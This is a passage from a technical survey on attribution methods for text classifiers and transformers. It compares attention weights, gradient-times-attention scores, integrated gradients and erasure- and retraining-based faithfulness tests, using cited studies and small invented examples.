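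Scores can also depend on differences in attention weights that don't affect the prediction. If two tokens have identical value vectors, moving attention from one to the other changes their scores but leaves the head's output unchanged. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves a broader version of this. When a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have components (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of attention weights generally give the same output. This problem is limited, because we can read off the weights the model used and don't have to infer them from the output.

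### Positions are not words

In a transformer, the attention weight on "superb" applies to the vector at that word's position, which also carries information from other words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* used gradients to estimate how much of each internal vector in BERT came from the token at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. By the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

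A trained linear map could still identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. The 10.7% share is also large for texts that averaged 58 tokens, where an equal share would be under 2%. The vector at "superb" is therefore still recognisable as that of "superb", but most of its content came from other tokens, and a high score for the position may be due to any of that content. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* found that, in every model it tested, attention correlated more strongly with the importance of internal vectors than with the importance of the input tokens.

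A plausible-looking attention map also doesn't show that each position still represents its word. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically sensible.

### What one layer leaves out

Because each layer adds the output of attention to the vector x already at the position, the decision depends, to first order, on the new vector x′ through

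x′ · ∂d/∂x′ = x · ∂d/∂x′ + (a₁g₁ + … + aₙgₙ)

if we take the value vectors after multiplication by the output matrix and sum over heads. The scores cover only the part in brackets. Everything that earlier layers brought to the position is in x, and the scores for this layer leave it out. If the classification token picks up "superb" in layer 3 and carries it to the end, the scores in layer 12 may be near zero for "superb" even though it decided the outcome. The omitted part can be the larger one: Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, cite studies of BERT in which attention had a relatively small impact compared with the vector it was added to.

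Adding up the scores of all layers doesn't solve the problem. Information may pass from "superb" to "acting" in layer 2 and from "acting" to the classification token in layer 5. The sum counts this information twice and credits "acting" for the second step.

Several methods are instead designed to trace information through the whole network. The simplest, attention rollout, averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the vector that bypasses attention, and multiplies the results together. It assumes that attention and the bypass matter equally, and it ignores the value vectors. Ferrando and colleagues replace the attention weights with a measure of how close each token's contribution is to the layer's output, including layer normalisation and the bypass. On sentiment and grammar tasks, removing the tokens this method ranked highest reduced the predicted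 probability by 58% more, on average, than removing those chosen by the best version of integrated gradients. But its scores are never negative, and they measure how much each token contributed to the classification token's vector, not whether that contribution favoured a particular class.

*DePass* (2025) does account for the class. It splits every internal vector into one part per input token and carries the parts through all the layers. At the end, the parts add up to the raw score of the chosen output. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) lists several other methods, which combine gradients with relevance passed back from layer to layer. All of these methods lose the main advantage of gradient times attention, which is that it takes only one backward pass and one multiplication.

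### Rival definitions of importance

Even perfect knowledge of the model would not settle how much each token mattered, because "mattered" has several reasonable definitions. Serrano and Smith's "gold standard" is the smallest set of attention weights whose removal changes the decision. Most erasure studies use the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in output when a single token is removed. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average change in output when a token is added, taken over every possible order of adding the tokens one at a time.

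A small invented model shows how far a token's score and its importance can differ. The model's margin starts at −2, rises by 3 if the review contains "superb" or "wonderful" or both, and rises by 1 if it contains "fun". A review with all three words has a margin of 2.

| Word | Leave-one-out effect on margin | Shapley value | In the smallest decision-flipping set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 1.5 | yes |
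| wonderful | 0 | 1.5 | yes |
| fun | 1 | 1 | no |

"Fun" is the only word that matters by leave-one-out, but it is the least important of the three by Shapley value and is not in the smallest set that flips the decision. No ranking could agree with all three definitions of importance, so a claim that the score gave the wrong order is incomplete unless it specifies which definition it uses.

The definitions also give different kinds of answer. A smallest set lists words without giving each an amount, and a text may have more than one such set. Leave-one-out effects are amounts, but their sum need not equal the words' combined effect. Here they total 1, although the three words together raise the margin by 4. Shapley values add up to 4, but computing them involves considering an enormous number of orders in which words could be added and running the model on many text fragments unlike anything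 it saw in training.

Even when the amounts must add up to the total, there is more than one way to divide it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, since only that input limits the result. The Shapley value gives each input a half. The leave-one-out effect is 1 for each input, since setting either one to zero reduces the output to zero. They call the choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value "somewhat subjective". Both rules come from economics, where they divide the cost of a project among its participants, and people can reasonably disagree about which shares are fair.

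The original case for integrated gradients included the claim that it is the only method of its kind that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give other sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely. These axioms strengthen the case for integrated gradients but don't settle the choice, because somebody who prefers Shapley values can reject one of them.

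### Theorems for a one-layer model

Lopardo and colleagues proved how attention, gradients and LIME relate in their classifier, whose single attention layer has several heads.

Lopardo and colleagues prove that, for each head, the gradient with respect to a word's input vector is a sum of two terms. One arises because changing the input vector changes the word's value vector, and the other because it changes the word's key, and so the attention the word receives. Both terms are proportional to the attention weight, which helps explain why attention and gradients correlate at all. They warn that this may not hold in deeper models.

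A common score called gradient times input takes the dot product of this gradient with the word's vector. With a line of algebra, their theorem then gives, for each head,

aᵢgᵢ + sᵢaᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

where sᵢ is the raw attention score. The first term is the gradient-times-attention score, and the second contains the same aᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ) that appears when we rescale the weights after an erasure. So in this model the two gradient methods differ only in whether they count the word's influence on attention itself.

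Their theorem on LIME includes a second term alongside the product aᵢgᵢ, for the placeholder token that LIME substitutes for deleted words. In long documents with no repeated words, a word's LIME score is approximately one and a half times the difference between its own product and the placeholder's. A word whose product is close to the placeholder's therefore gets a score near zero, whatever its attention weight. The proof treats the softmax denominator as nearly constant when one word changes, so the result has no term corresponding to ḡ. The algebra of rescaling implies that the result should be most accurate when ḡ is small.

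Gradient times input and LIME thus both contain the product aᵢgᵢ, while attention alone lacks the factor gᵢ. This is a good argument for preferring the product to plain attention in a model of this kind, but it doesn't make the product an amount of importance, because each method adds or subtracts something different. Shapley values are also different, and Lopardo and colleagues cite a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) that attention weights are not Shapley values.

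In a small experiment on a deeper model, they trained a classifier with six layers of six heads on film reviews and compared LIME's scores for one negative review with the average attention in the first layer. The correlation was −0.42, but it was 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. In that review, attention was therefore a fair guide to which words had large effects, but not to whether those effects were positive or negative.

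## Erasure experiments on text classifiers

The algebra guarantees that the gradient-times-attention score ranks tokens correctly only for simple two-class models. The claim that it ranks them better than attention does in other classifiers rests mainly on two studies, from 2019 and 2021. Both erase items from the top of a ranking and count how many must be erased before the model changes its decision.

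### Zeroing attention weights

Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers on four datasets. The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB (ten classes), Amazon and Yelp (five each). The average text length ranged from 73 words for Amazon to 395 for IMDB.

Half of the models were flat, with one attention layer over all the words. The other half were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combined the words of each sentence into a sentence vector and a second that combined the sentence vectors. Each design came in three versions, with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder or no encoder. Serrano and Smith erased weights only in the last attention layer, so in the hierarchical models they ranked sentences. The texts had between 4 and 16 sentences on average.

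"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) first tests the effect of erasing one attention weight at a time. Erasing the highest weight usually changed the class probabilities more than erasing a random one did, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were similar. Attention therefore identifies influential items better than random choice does, but the effects were often tiny. In the hierarchical recurrent models, erasing the most-attended sentence changed the predicted class in only about 9–14% of texts, depending on the dataset.

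In the main experiment, they erased items in order from each of the three rankings and from a random ordering, renormalising the remaining weights, until the predicted class changed. They left out texts with only one item, and texts that kept their class even when zeros replaced the attention layer's whole output.

Ranking tokens by attention did clearly worse than ranking them by gradient. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking to flip the decision on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often reduced the number of erasures slightly further, so most of the improvement over attention came from the gradient.

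A test in their appendix, in which Serrano and Smith erased only the top item of each ranking, supports the product more strongly. The product's top item flipped the decision more often than attention's did in all 24 models, while the gradient's top item flipped it less often than attention's in 14 of them. The formula would lead one to expect this, since the gradient alone can rank an item first even when it receives almost no attention. For someone who looks only at the top item, the product is a better guide than attention or the gradient alone.

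In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, though their product still often beat both. These models also changed their decisions after far fewer erasures. In the flat Amazon model without an encoder, between 0.5% and 12.4% of texts needed more than half of their words erased, depending on the ranking.

With recurrent encoders, decisions often flipped very late, whichever ranking Serrano and Smith used. For some combinations of model and ranking, the typical text kept its class until nearly every item was gone. They suspect that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence for a class over many positions, so some of it remains available after most of the weights are set to zero. Decisions flipped much sooner in the flat convolutional models, which mix words only locally, and this supports their explanation. Late flips also limit how useful a ranking can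 be, because if a decision depends on hundreds of tokens together, even a correct list of them explains little.

### Removing whole tokens

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) compared the same three rankings but removed whole tokens from the input. They used five two-class datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. Their five encoders were an LSTM, a GRU, a convolutional network, BERT, and a feed-forward network that processes each word on its own.

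Chrysostomou and Aletras put a separate attention layer on top of BERT and took the weights and gradients from that layer only. Each token had a single weight, as in the other models. They left testing the attention heads inside BERT to future work, so their results are not direct evidence about scores from a transformer's own heads.

Chrysostomou and Aletras mainly measure the fraction of tokens removed before a decision flip. For a text of *n* tokens, this is the smallest *k*/*n* for which removing the top *k* tokens changes the predicted class, so lower is better. The table gives averages over the datasets and over two ways of computing attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras report the averages for the first three rankings, and the averages for integrated gradients and word omission are calculated from their figures for the individual datasets. Word omission ranks tokens by how much removing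 each one alone changes the probability of the predicted class.

| Encoder | Attention | Gradient | Product | Integrated gradients | Word omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, with attention on top | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GRU | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Feed-forward | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

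The product beats attention with every encoder, but by much more when the encoder doesn't mix words. With BERT it is no better than the gradient alone, and either ranking requires removing about half of the text to flip the decision. Chrysostomou and Aletras found the same pattern when they removed only the top token. With the feed-forward encoder, removing the product's top token flipped the decision in 13.7% of texts, compared with 8.0% for attention. With BERT, the figures were 5.7% and 4.8%.

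The feed-forward encoder processes each word separately, so removing a token has exactly the same effect as zeroing its attention weight and renormalising. With two classes and a linear final layer, the product ranking then finds the smallest set of tokens whose removal flips the prediction, apart from the effect of any constants in that layer. Its result of 0.17 should therefore be close to the lowest fraction any ranking could achieve. Ranking by attention required removing more than twice that fraction.

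Word omission did badly on the same model, even though it measures the true effect of removing each token. A ranking can be perfectly accurate about single tokens and still be poor at finding the set that a decision depends on. The invented review with "fun", "superb" and "slow" shows how. With renormalisation, word omission ranks the words "superb", "slow", "fun". Removing the first two leaves only "fun", and the model still predicts "positive". The product ranks them "superb", "fun", "slow", and removing the first two flips the decision.

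With recurrent encoders, integrated gradients did considerably better than the product, at 0.33 against 0.44 for the LSTM. Chrysostomou and Aletras compare the other methods on the original models with the product on models they modified, and the product does better in 40 of 50 cases. Their modification learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, regardless of context, and scales the word's contribution to the weighted sum by it. This reduced the fraction for the product from 0.52 to 0.29 with BERT and from 0.44 to 0.20 with the LSTM, with almost no loss of accuracy. When they apply the other methods to the modified models too, integrated gradients does about as well as the product on average with BERT and the LSTM. Their study is therefore good evidence that the product beats attention, but only weak evidence that it beats other methods.

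### What winning the comparison shows

If a classifier's decision changes after erasing the top 5 tokens in one ranking but only after erasing the top 20 in another, the second ranking did not start with the smallest set of tokens whose erasure changes the decision. The first ranking may not have either, since erasing just two tokens might be enough.

A method that ranks tokens better than other methods that take little compute may still be far from the best available answer. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared popular methods with a random search, which tries many sets of tokens and keeps the best. They allowed each method up to about 1,000 passes through a BERT classifier. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, removing the tokens chosen by integrated gradients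 lowered the probability of the predicted class by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 87 points for the tokens found by random search. They did not test gradient times attention.

The comparison also somewhat favours gradients, because both studies judge the rankings by erasure, and the gradient-times-attention product estimates the effect of erasure. Attention weights were never designed to predict that effect. This is not a problem for anyone who defines importance by erasure, but the experiments cannot also justify that definition.

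Counting erasures until a flip is a crude measure. Suppose a model classifies a ten-token review as positive as long as it contains "superb" or "wonderful". A ranking with "superb" first and "wonderful" last scores 1.0, the worst possible score, even though it places one of the two words correctly. A ranking with both words at the bottom gets the same score. The measure also depends on the model's initial confidence, since a low-confidence prediction flips after fewer erasures.

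*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) tested six faithfulness measures by how often each rated a real explanation method's output above random scores. The two measures based on decision flips, including the fraction of tokens removed before the decision flips, came last. Comprehensiveness, the fall in probability after removing the top tokens, and sufficiency, the fall after keeping only those tokens, did best. The test assumes that real methods are more faithful than random scores, which is plausible on average but not certain for any given text. In one example, LIME's explanation of a film review ranked best of four by the fraction of tokens and worst by sufficiency.

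More data will not remove disagreements of this kind. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third common measure can each rank two explanations of the same output in the opposite order from the others. They argue that people have to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, listing the principal reasons for the decision. For such a notice, whether the first few reasons are right may matter more than how many items it takes to flip the decision.

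Serrano and Smith list several limits of their study. They tested only classification, where a flip is informative because most small changes don't cause one. In translation or language modelling, with thousands of possible outputs, almost any erasure might change the top choice. Their definition of importance ignores items that push strongly towards a class that doesn't win. They tested only final attention layers, and not the multi-headed attention of transformers. They also ranked the vectors that reach the attention layer, which may already have mixed many words together, and they call this the lowest standard that attention could be expected to meet. Chrysostomou and Aletras set a higher standard by removing the words themselves, and gradient times attention still beats attention alone on that test.

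### Texts unlike the training data

One objection to both studies is that erased inputs are unlike the training data, and this alone may change the predicted class. The best-known demonstration uses images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant colour. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier fell from about 77% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 64%, which shows that most of the information was still there but the original model could not use it.

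How much accuracy a text classifier loses when words are removed depends on how they are removed. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from the inputs of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model, in five ways. Hiding tokens from the attention mechanism and replacing them with a special mask token lowered accuracy the least. Replacing token vectors with zeros lowered it by up to 10 percentage points more. Deleting tokens outright, which is closer to what Chrysostomou and Aletras did, lowered it by up to about 5 points more than the best method.

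Erasing parts of an input can also push predictions towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that a classifier of brain scans tended to predict "healthy" when parts of the image were missing, even if the tumour was still visible. They reduced the bias with a simple linear correction to the model's raw class scores, which also helped on medical questions with missing words. A bias like this would distort counts of decision flips. If removing words pushes predictions towards "negative", positive reviews will flip early under any ranking, and negative reviews may never flip.

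Hase and colleagues nevertheless reject the usual form of the objection. They argue that, for a particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the drop in confidence. They worry instead that the model never learned how to handle such inputs, so its response depends partly on accidents such as its random initialization, whereas people who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

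To reduce this problem, they trained models on ordinary texts together with copies that had most of their tokens removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on erased texts rose by up to 23 points. Erasure then had much less effect, and erasing the sets of tokens found by random search lowered the predicted probability by up to 24 points less than in ordinary models. Erasure therefore probably has large effects on ordinary classifiers partly because the inputs are unfamiliar.

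This casts more doubt on the two studies' figures than on their comparison of rankings. If strange inputs alone caused the flips, a random order would flip decisions about as fast as any other, but random orders generally did worst in Serrano and Smith's models with encoders. Serrano and Smith also measured how much of the original attention each ranking had removed by the time of the flip. For most models, this total was often at least 0.25 lower for the gradient and product rankings than for the attention ranking. The gradient and product rankings therefore flipped decisions sooner while removing less of the original attention. Greater damage to the input does not easily explain this. The comparison is least reliable when flips come late, because by then every ranking has left an unnatural text.

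### Retraining on masked inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures that model's accuracy. Because the new model was trained on damaged inputs, a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed features were informative. The ranking passes if accuracy falls further than it does after random removal.

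They illustrate the advantage of retraining with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carry information about the label. The worst possible ranking puts those four last, yet removing features in that order quickly destroys the original model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy stays high until the removals reach the four informative features.

However, retraining measures the information in the data, which can differ from the information the model uses. In the example, the other 12 features share a source of noise with the informative four, and a linear model can use them to subtract that noise. The original model may therefore have depended on them, even though they don't predict the label by themselves.

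Redundant words cause another problem. If a ranking correctly identifies "superb" as the word a model used, a model retrained without it can learn to use "wonderful" instead, and accuracy will not fall. To deal with this, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain, compute a new ranking with the retrained model, mask the next 10%, and so on. They apply this to an LSTM with an attention layer and to RoBERTa, on eight datasets.

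Madsen and colleagues found better results for attention than the decision-flip studies did. On their scale, 0 means a ranking is no better than random, and 100 means it destroys all performance at once. For the LSTM on film reviews from IMDB, attention scored 30 and integrated gradients 33. On single sentences from film reviews, the scores were 16 and 38. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, attention scored 37 and integrated gradients −14, which is worse than random. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so no ranking can be recommended in general. They tested gradients with respect to the input, with and without multiplying by the input, but not the product of attention and its gradient.

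Madsen and colleagues also found that performance tended to fall most when the first 10% or 20% of tokens were masked. They infer that importance measures are most reliable for the top fifth of tokens and become noisy further down. But performance could also level off after 20% because few informative tokens were left to remove, so the evidence for noise is indirect. It still matters for the fraction-of-tokens measure. With BERT, removing tokens in the order of the product ranking changed the decision only after about half of them were gone, so the result depended partly on the lower-ranked tokens, where Madsen and colleagues consider the ranking least reliable.

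Retraining takes a great deal of computation, and it tests a new model instead of the one that made the decision. The masking can also leak the correct label to the retrained model. If a ranking always masks "bad" in negative reviews and leaves it in positive ones, the model can learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. Madsen and colleagues sometimes saw performance rise as they masked more tokens, which they attribute to such leaks. They argue that leaks can make a ranking look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

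A good retraining score can also mislead. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred image importance maps from various methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurred maps make the test remove whole patches instead of scattered pixels, and patches are harder to reconstruct from their surroundings. The experiments do not cover text, where importance often falls on separate words, but a token ranking could in principle score better in the same way, by removing whole phrases.

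Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid repeated retraining by including masked text in fine-tuning. In half of the examples, they mask a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all. Masked inputs then resemble the training data of the model being explained, which they check with a statistical test. Across 16 datasets, rankings obtained by masking tokens were generally more faithful than rankings based on gradients. The approach requires control over how the model is trained, so it cannot help explain the decisions of a finished classifier.

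## Whether the score gets the direction of influence right

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, give the example of a Yelp review that praises "good service" but complains of "horrible garbage". The model predicted a negative rating, and attention gave both phrases positive weights, as if the praise had supported that prediction. The gradient-times-attention score can be negative, and in a two-class model with a single margin, its sign is always right if erasing a token leaves the other weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues measured how often the sign is right in other models.

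### The sign-violation test

For each input, the test removes the token with the largest absolute score and compares the probability of the predicted class before and after. The probability should fall if the score is positive and rise if it is negative. If the probability moves the other way, the result counts as a sign violation. Liu and colleagues removed the token in three ways (deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token) and averaged the results.

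They tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets covering six tasks: sentiment, topic, paraphrase detection, inference between sentences, question answering, and questions about images. For the text tasks, they used recurrent and convolutional encoders with two kinds of attention. For the image questions, they used two simpler attention models and two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT. In the image tasks, a "token" could be a region of the image.

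They also tested versions of the product that kept only part of the gradient. The table gives the share of inputs with a violation.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 (image questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

If each token has a single attention weight, these four scores rank only two different tokens first. Multiplying an attention weight by the gradient's sign doesn't change the weight's absolute value, so the first two rows both test the token with the most attention. The last two rows both test the token with the largest product of attention and gradient.

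The third row treats every token as supporting the prediction, so its violation rate is the share of inputs in which the token ranked highest by the product opposed the prediction. On Yelp, this rate was 15%. Restoring the sign lowered it to 2%, so the sign must have correctly identified an opposing token in at least 13% of inputs. The sign was less reliable for the token with the most attention, where it only cut violations from 31% to 16%. This is probably because that token often has a gradient near zero, and the sign of such a small gradient is a poor guide to the effect of removing the token altogether.

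Deleting a token also redistributes its attention to the other tokens, which can reverse the sign of the effect, as it did for "fun" in the invented three-word review. To first order, this happens only when the average gradient of the other tokens has the same sign as the deleted token's gradient and is further from zero. The low rates in the last row suggest that this seldom happens to the top-scored token. It may be more common for lower-ranked tokens, which the test doesn't cover.

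The test also ignores the size of a violation, so a token whose removal raises the probability by 0.001 counts as much against a method as one whose removal raises it by 0.5. This could make attention look worse than it is, since the token with the most attention may be a comma whose removal barely changes the probability either way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test also shares the usual weaknesses of erasure.

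### Transformers and deeper networks

The product got the top token's sign wrong far more often on transformers than on simpler models. Its average violation rate was 28.7% on VisualBERT and LXMERT and 6.9% on the other models. Liu and colleagues describe the increase as 14 percentage points, but their averages give 22. An increase of 14 points would fit the 21.2% rate of a related method, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) proposed in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*.

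The score still did better than most of the alternatives. On the transformers, attention had a violation rate of 45.4%, integrated gradients 41.9%, and random scores 46.8%. Multiplying the input vectors by their gradients did worse than random, at 50.1%.

The difference in task may account for part of the increase between architectures, because the transformers only answered questions about images while most of the other models classified text. Liu and colleagues also took the product from the last attention layer alone, which omits what earlier layers had already passed on. A separate experiment gives better evidence that depth matters. When they added non-linear layers to their recurrent and convolutional models on two sentiment datasets, violations rose for almost every method. This fits the algebra, since each non-linear layer can make the slope a less reliable guide to the effect of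 erasure.

The product's advantage in ranking tokens also disappeared on the transformers. Liu and colleagues ignored direction and compared the size of each token's score with the size of the measured effect of removing it. The rank correlation was 0.36 for attention and 0.13 for the product. Attention also did better when they removed progressively more of the top-ranked tokens and measured the model's performance. The product was therefore better than attention at telling support from opposition, but worse at finding the tokens with the largest effects. This weakens the assumption that the product's success in simple classifiers carries over to transformers.

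The usual measures of faithfulness did not reveal the sign errors. For LXMERT, Liu and colleagues compared inputs with different levels of sign violation on four such measures, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and found nearly the same distribution of results at every level. They suggest this is because the measures depend on many tokens at once, and the lower-ranked tokens often had the right sign. The rank correlation could not have detected the errors because it uses absolute scores.

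### What to do with negative products

In a transformer, the same token may support the prediction through one head and oppose it through another, so the ranking depends on how the products are combined. If aₕ is the token's attention weight in head h and gₕ is the gradient for that weight, the main options are:

- signed: Σₕ aₕgₕ
- positive part: Σₕ max(0, aₕgₕ)
- absolute value of the sum: |Σₕ aₕgₕ|
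- sum of absolute values: Σₕ |aₕgₕ|

Averaging over heads instead of adding only divides every score by the same number. The choice among the four, however, can change the ranking completely. Here is an invented example with two heads:

| Word | Head 1 | Head 2 | Signed | Positive part | Absolute value of sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
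| fun | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| though | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| slow | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

"Superb" ranks first by the signed score, "slow" by the absolute value of the sum, and "though" by the other two. To first order, the signed score estimates the effect of erasing the word's weights in both heads at once, and its absolute value estimates the size of that effect. The positive part estimates the effect of erasing the word only in the heads where it helped, so "though" ranks first by that score although erasing it in both heads would hardly matter. The positive part also gives "slow" a score of zero, the same as a word with no influence.

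Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, use the absolute value of the sum for GPT models. They take the gradient of the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the correct label. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of that label's probability, its gradient is the gradient of the probability multiplied by the same negative number for every token, so ranking by absolute value gives the same order as using the probability itself. They report similar results when taking absolute values separately for each head, so the kind of cancellation in the row for "though" apparently mattered little there.

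### Methods that keep only the positive part

Most of the methods that build on the product discard its negative values. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, use a relevance score in place of the attention weight. They compute it by passing the prediction backwards through the network and dividing it among the inputs of each layer. For each attention layer they then form the matrix

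Ā = I + meanₕ (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Here ∇A holds the gradients for the attention weights, R holds the relevance scores, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ replaces negative values with zero. As in attention rollout, I is the identity matrix, and multiplying the matrices Ā of all layers gives a score for each token's influence on the classification token.

Their 2021 method drops the relevance scores and uses the attention weights themselves:

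Ā = meanₕ (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

For a model with ordinary self-attention, the method starts with the identity matrix as the table of scores S and updates S to S + ĀS at each layer. The two methods performed almost equally on an image classifier, which Chefer and colleagues take as a sign that the relevance step is unnecessary.

Chefer and colleagues' main evidence from text comes from testing the 2020 method on BERT. They compared the top-ranked tokens in film reviews with passages that people had marked as reasons for the correct label. The method agreed with people better than attention and the other methods they tried. But agreement with people measures plausibility more than faithfulness, and since people marked only supporting passages, a method's score doesn't drop if it ignores words that count against the label. In their ablations, Chefer and colleagues removed the gradients or used a single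 layer, but they did not test restoring negative values.

Both methods produce final scores that are never negative, yet they had the lowest violation rates of all the methods Liu and colleagues tried on transformers, 26.5% for the 2020 method and 21.2% for the 2021 one. Discarding opposing contributions can lower the violation rate because it makes the top token more likely to be one that supports the prediction, and a positive score for that token is correct. A low violation rate therefore doesn't mean that a method can identify the words that opposed a prediction.

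Grad-SAM, which Barkan and colleagues apply to BERT, also keeps only the positive part, because it sets negative gradients to zero and attention weights can't be negative. To test whether this helps, Barkan and colleagues kept the 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest (30% for IMDB), masked the rest, and measured how well BERT could still classify the text. The results are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

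| Ranking | Film sentences (SST) | AG News | Film reviews (IMDB) | Reading questions (MultiRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, nothing masked | 0.904 | 0.942 | 0.957 | 0.682 |
| Attention | 0.801 | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Signed product | 0.810 | 0.778 | 0.743 | 0.636 |
| Positive gradients only, no attention | 0.819 | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.657 |
| Positive part of product | 0.823 | 0.921 | 0.949 | 0.662 |

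The positive part outperforms the signed product on all four datasets. The margin is wide on two of them, where the signed product is worse than plain attention. Positive gradients without attention do almost as well as the full method, so most of the improvement comes from removing negative values. The positive part also outperformed the signed product on every dataset in the reverse test, where Barkan and colleagues masked the top 20% of tokens and measured the fall in accuracy. On AG News, however, attention from the classification token did better than Grad-SAM, with a fall of 17.7 percentage points compared with 14.0.

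Barkan and colleagues explain that BERT has many attention weights close to zero with negative gradients. The product of each such weight and its gradient is tiny, but together these products can cancel the few large positive ones. This is good evidence against summing signed products over all of BERT, but weaker evidence against negative scores in general, because each token's total may combine thousands of products, and a first-order estimate of the effect of setting so many weights to zero at once may be very inaccurate.

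Discarding negative values also helps when the aim is to find objects in pictures. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DEX-AR* on models that generate text about images, using gradients without multiplying them by attention. With the last layer only, the overlap between their heatmaps and the true outlines of objects rose from 24.5% to 33.1% on LLaVA, but by only 0.65 points on PaliGemma. Even the larger gain is only in locating objects, and a method can locate a bus in a photograph without identifying which parts of the photograph counted against "bus". Huang and Chan also set negative values to zero in their method for decoder-only language models.

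### The case for keeping negative gradients

In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) argue that researchers have discarded negative gradients largely out of habit. They compare three versions of the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues on image classifiers, in which each layer contributes

- positive: I + meanₕ (max(0, ∇A) ⊙ A)
- complete: I + meanₕ (∇A ⊙ A)
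- absolute: I + meanₕ (|∇A| ⊙ A)

The absolute version highlighted much the same regions regardless of class, so it couldn't explain why the model preferred one class to another. The complete version worked well on pictures with two objects, such as a zebra and an elephant. For the zebra class, it gave the zebra positive scores and the elephant negative ones, with less background noise than the positive version.

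But the complete version failed on pictures of a single object. Cui and colleagues think this is because the model's 999 other classes all depend on the same region, and their combined influence has no clear direction. They suggest either attaching a picture of a second object or explaining the difference between two class scores instead of a single score. The second remedy helped them find that a classifier associated a bald eagle's white head with the class "kite" because the training pictures labelled "kite" included many bald eagles.

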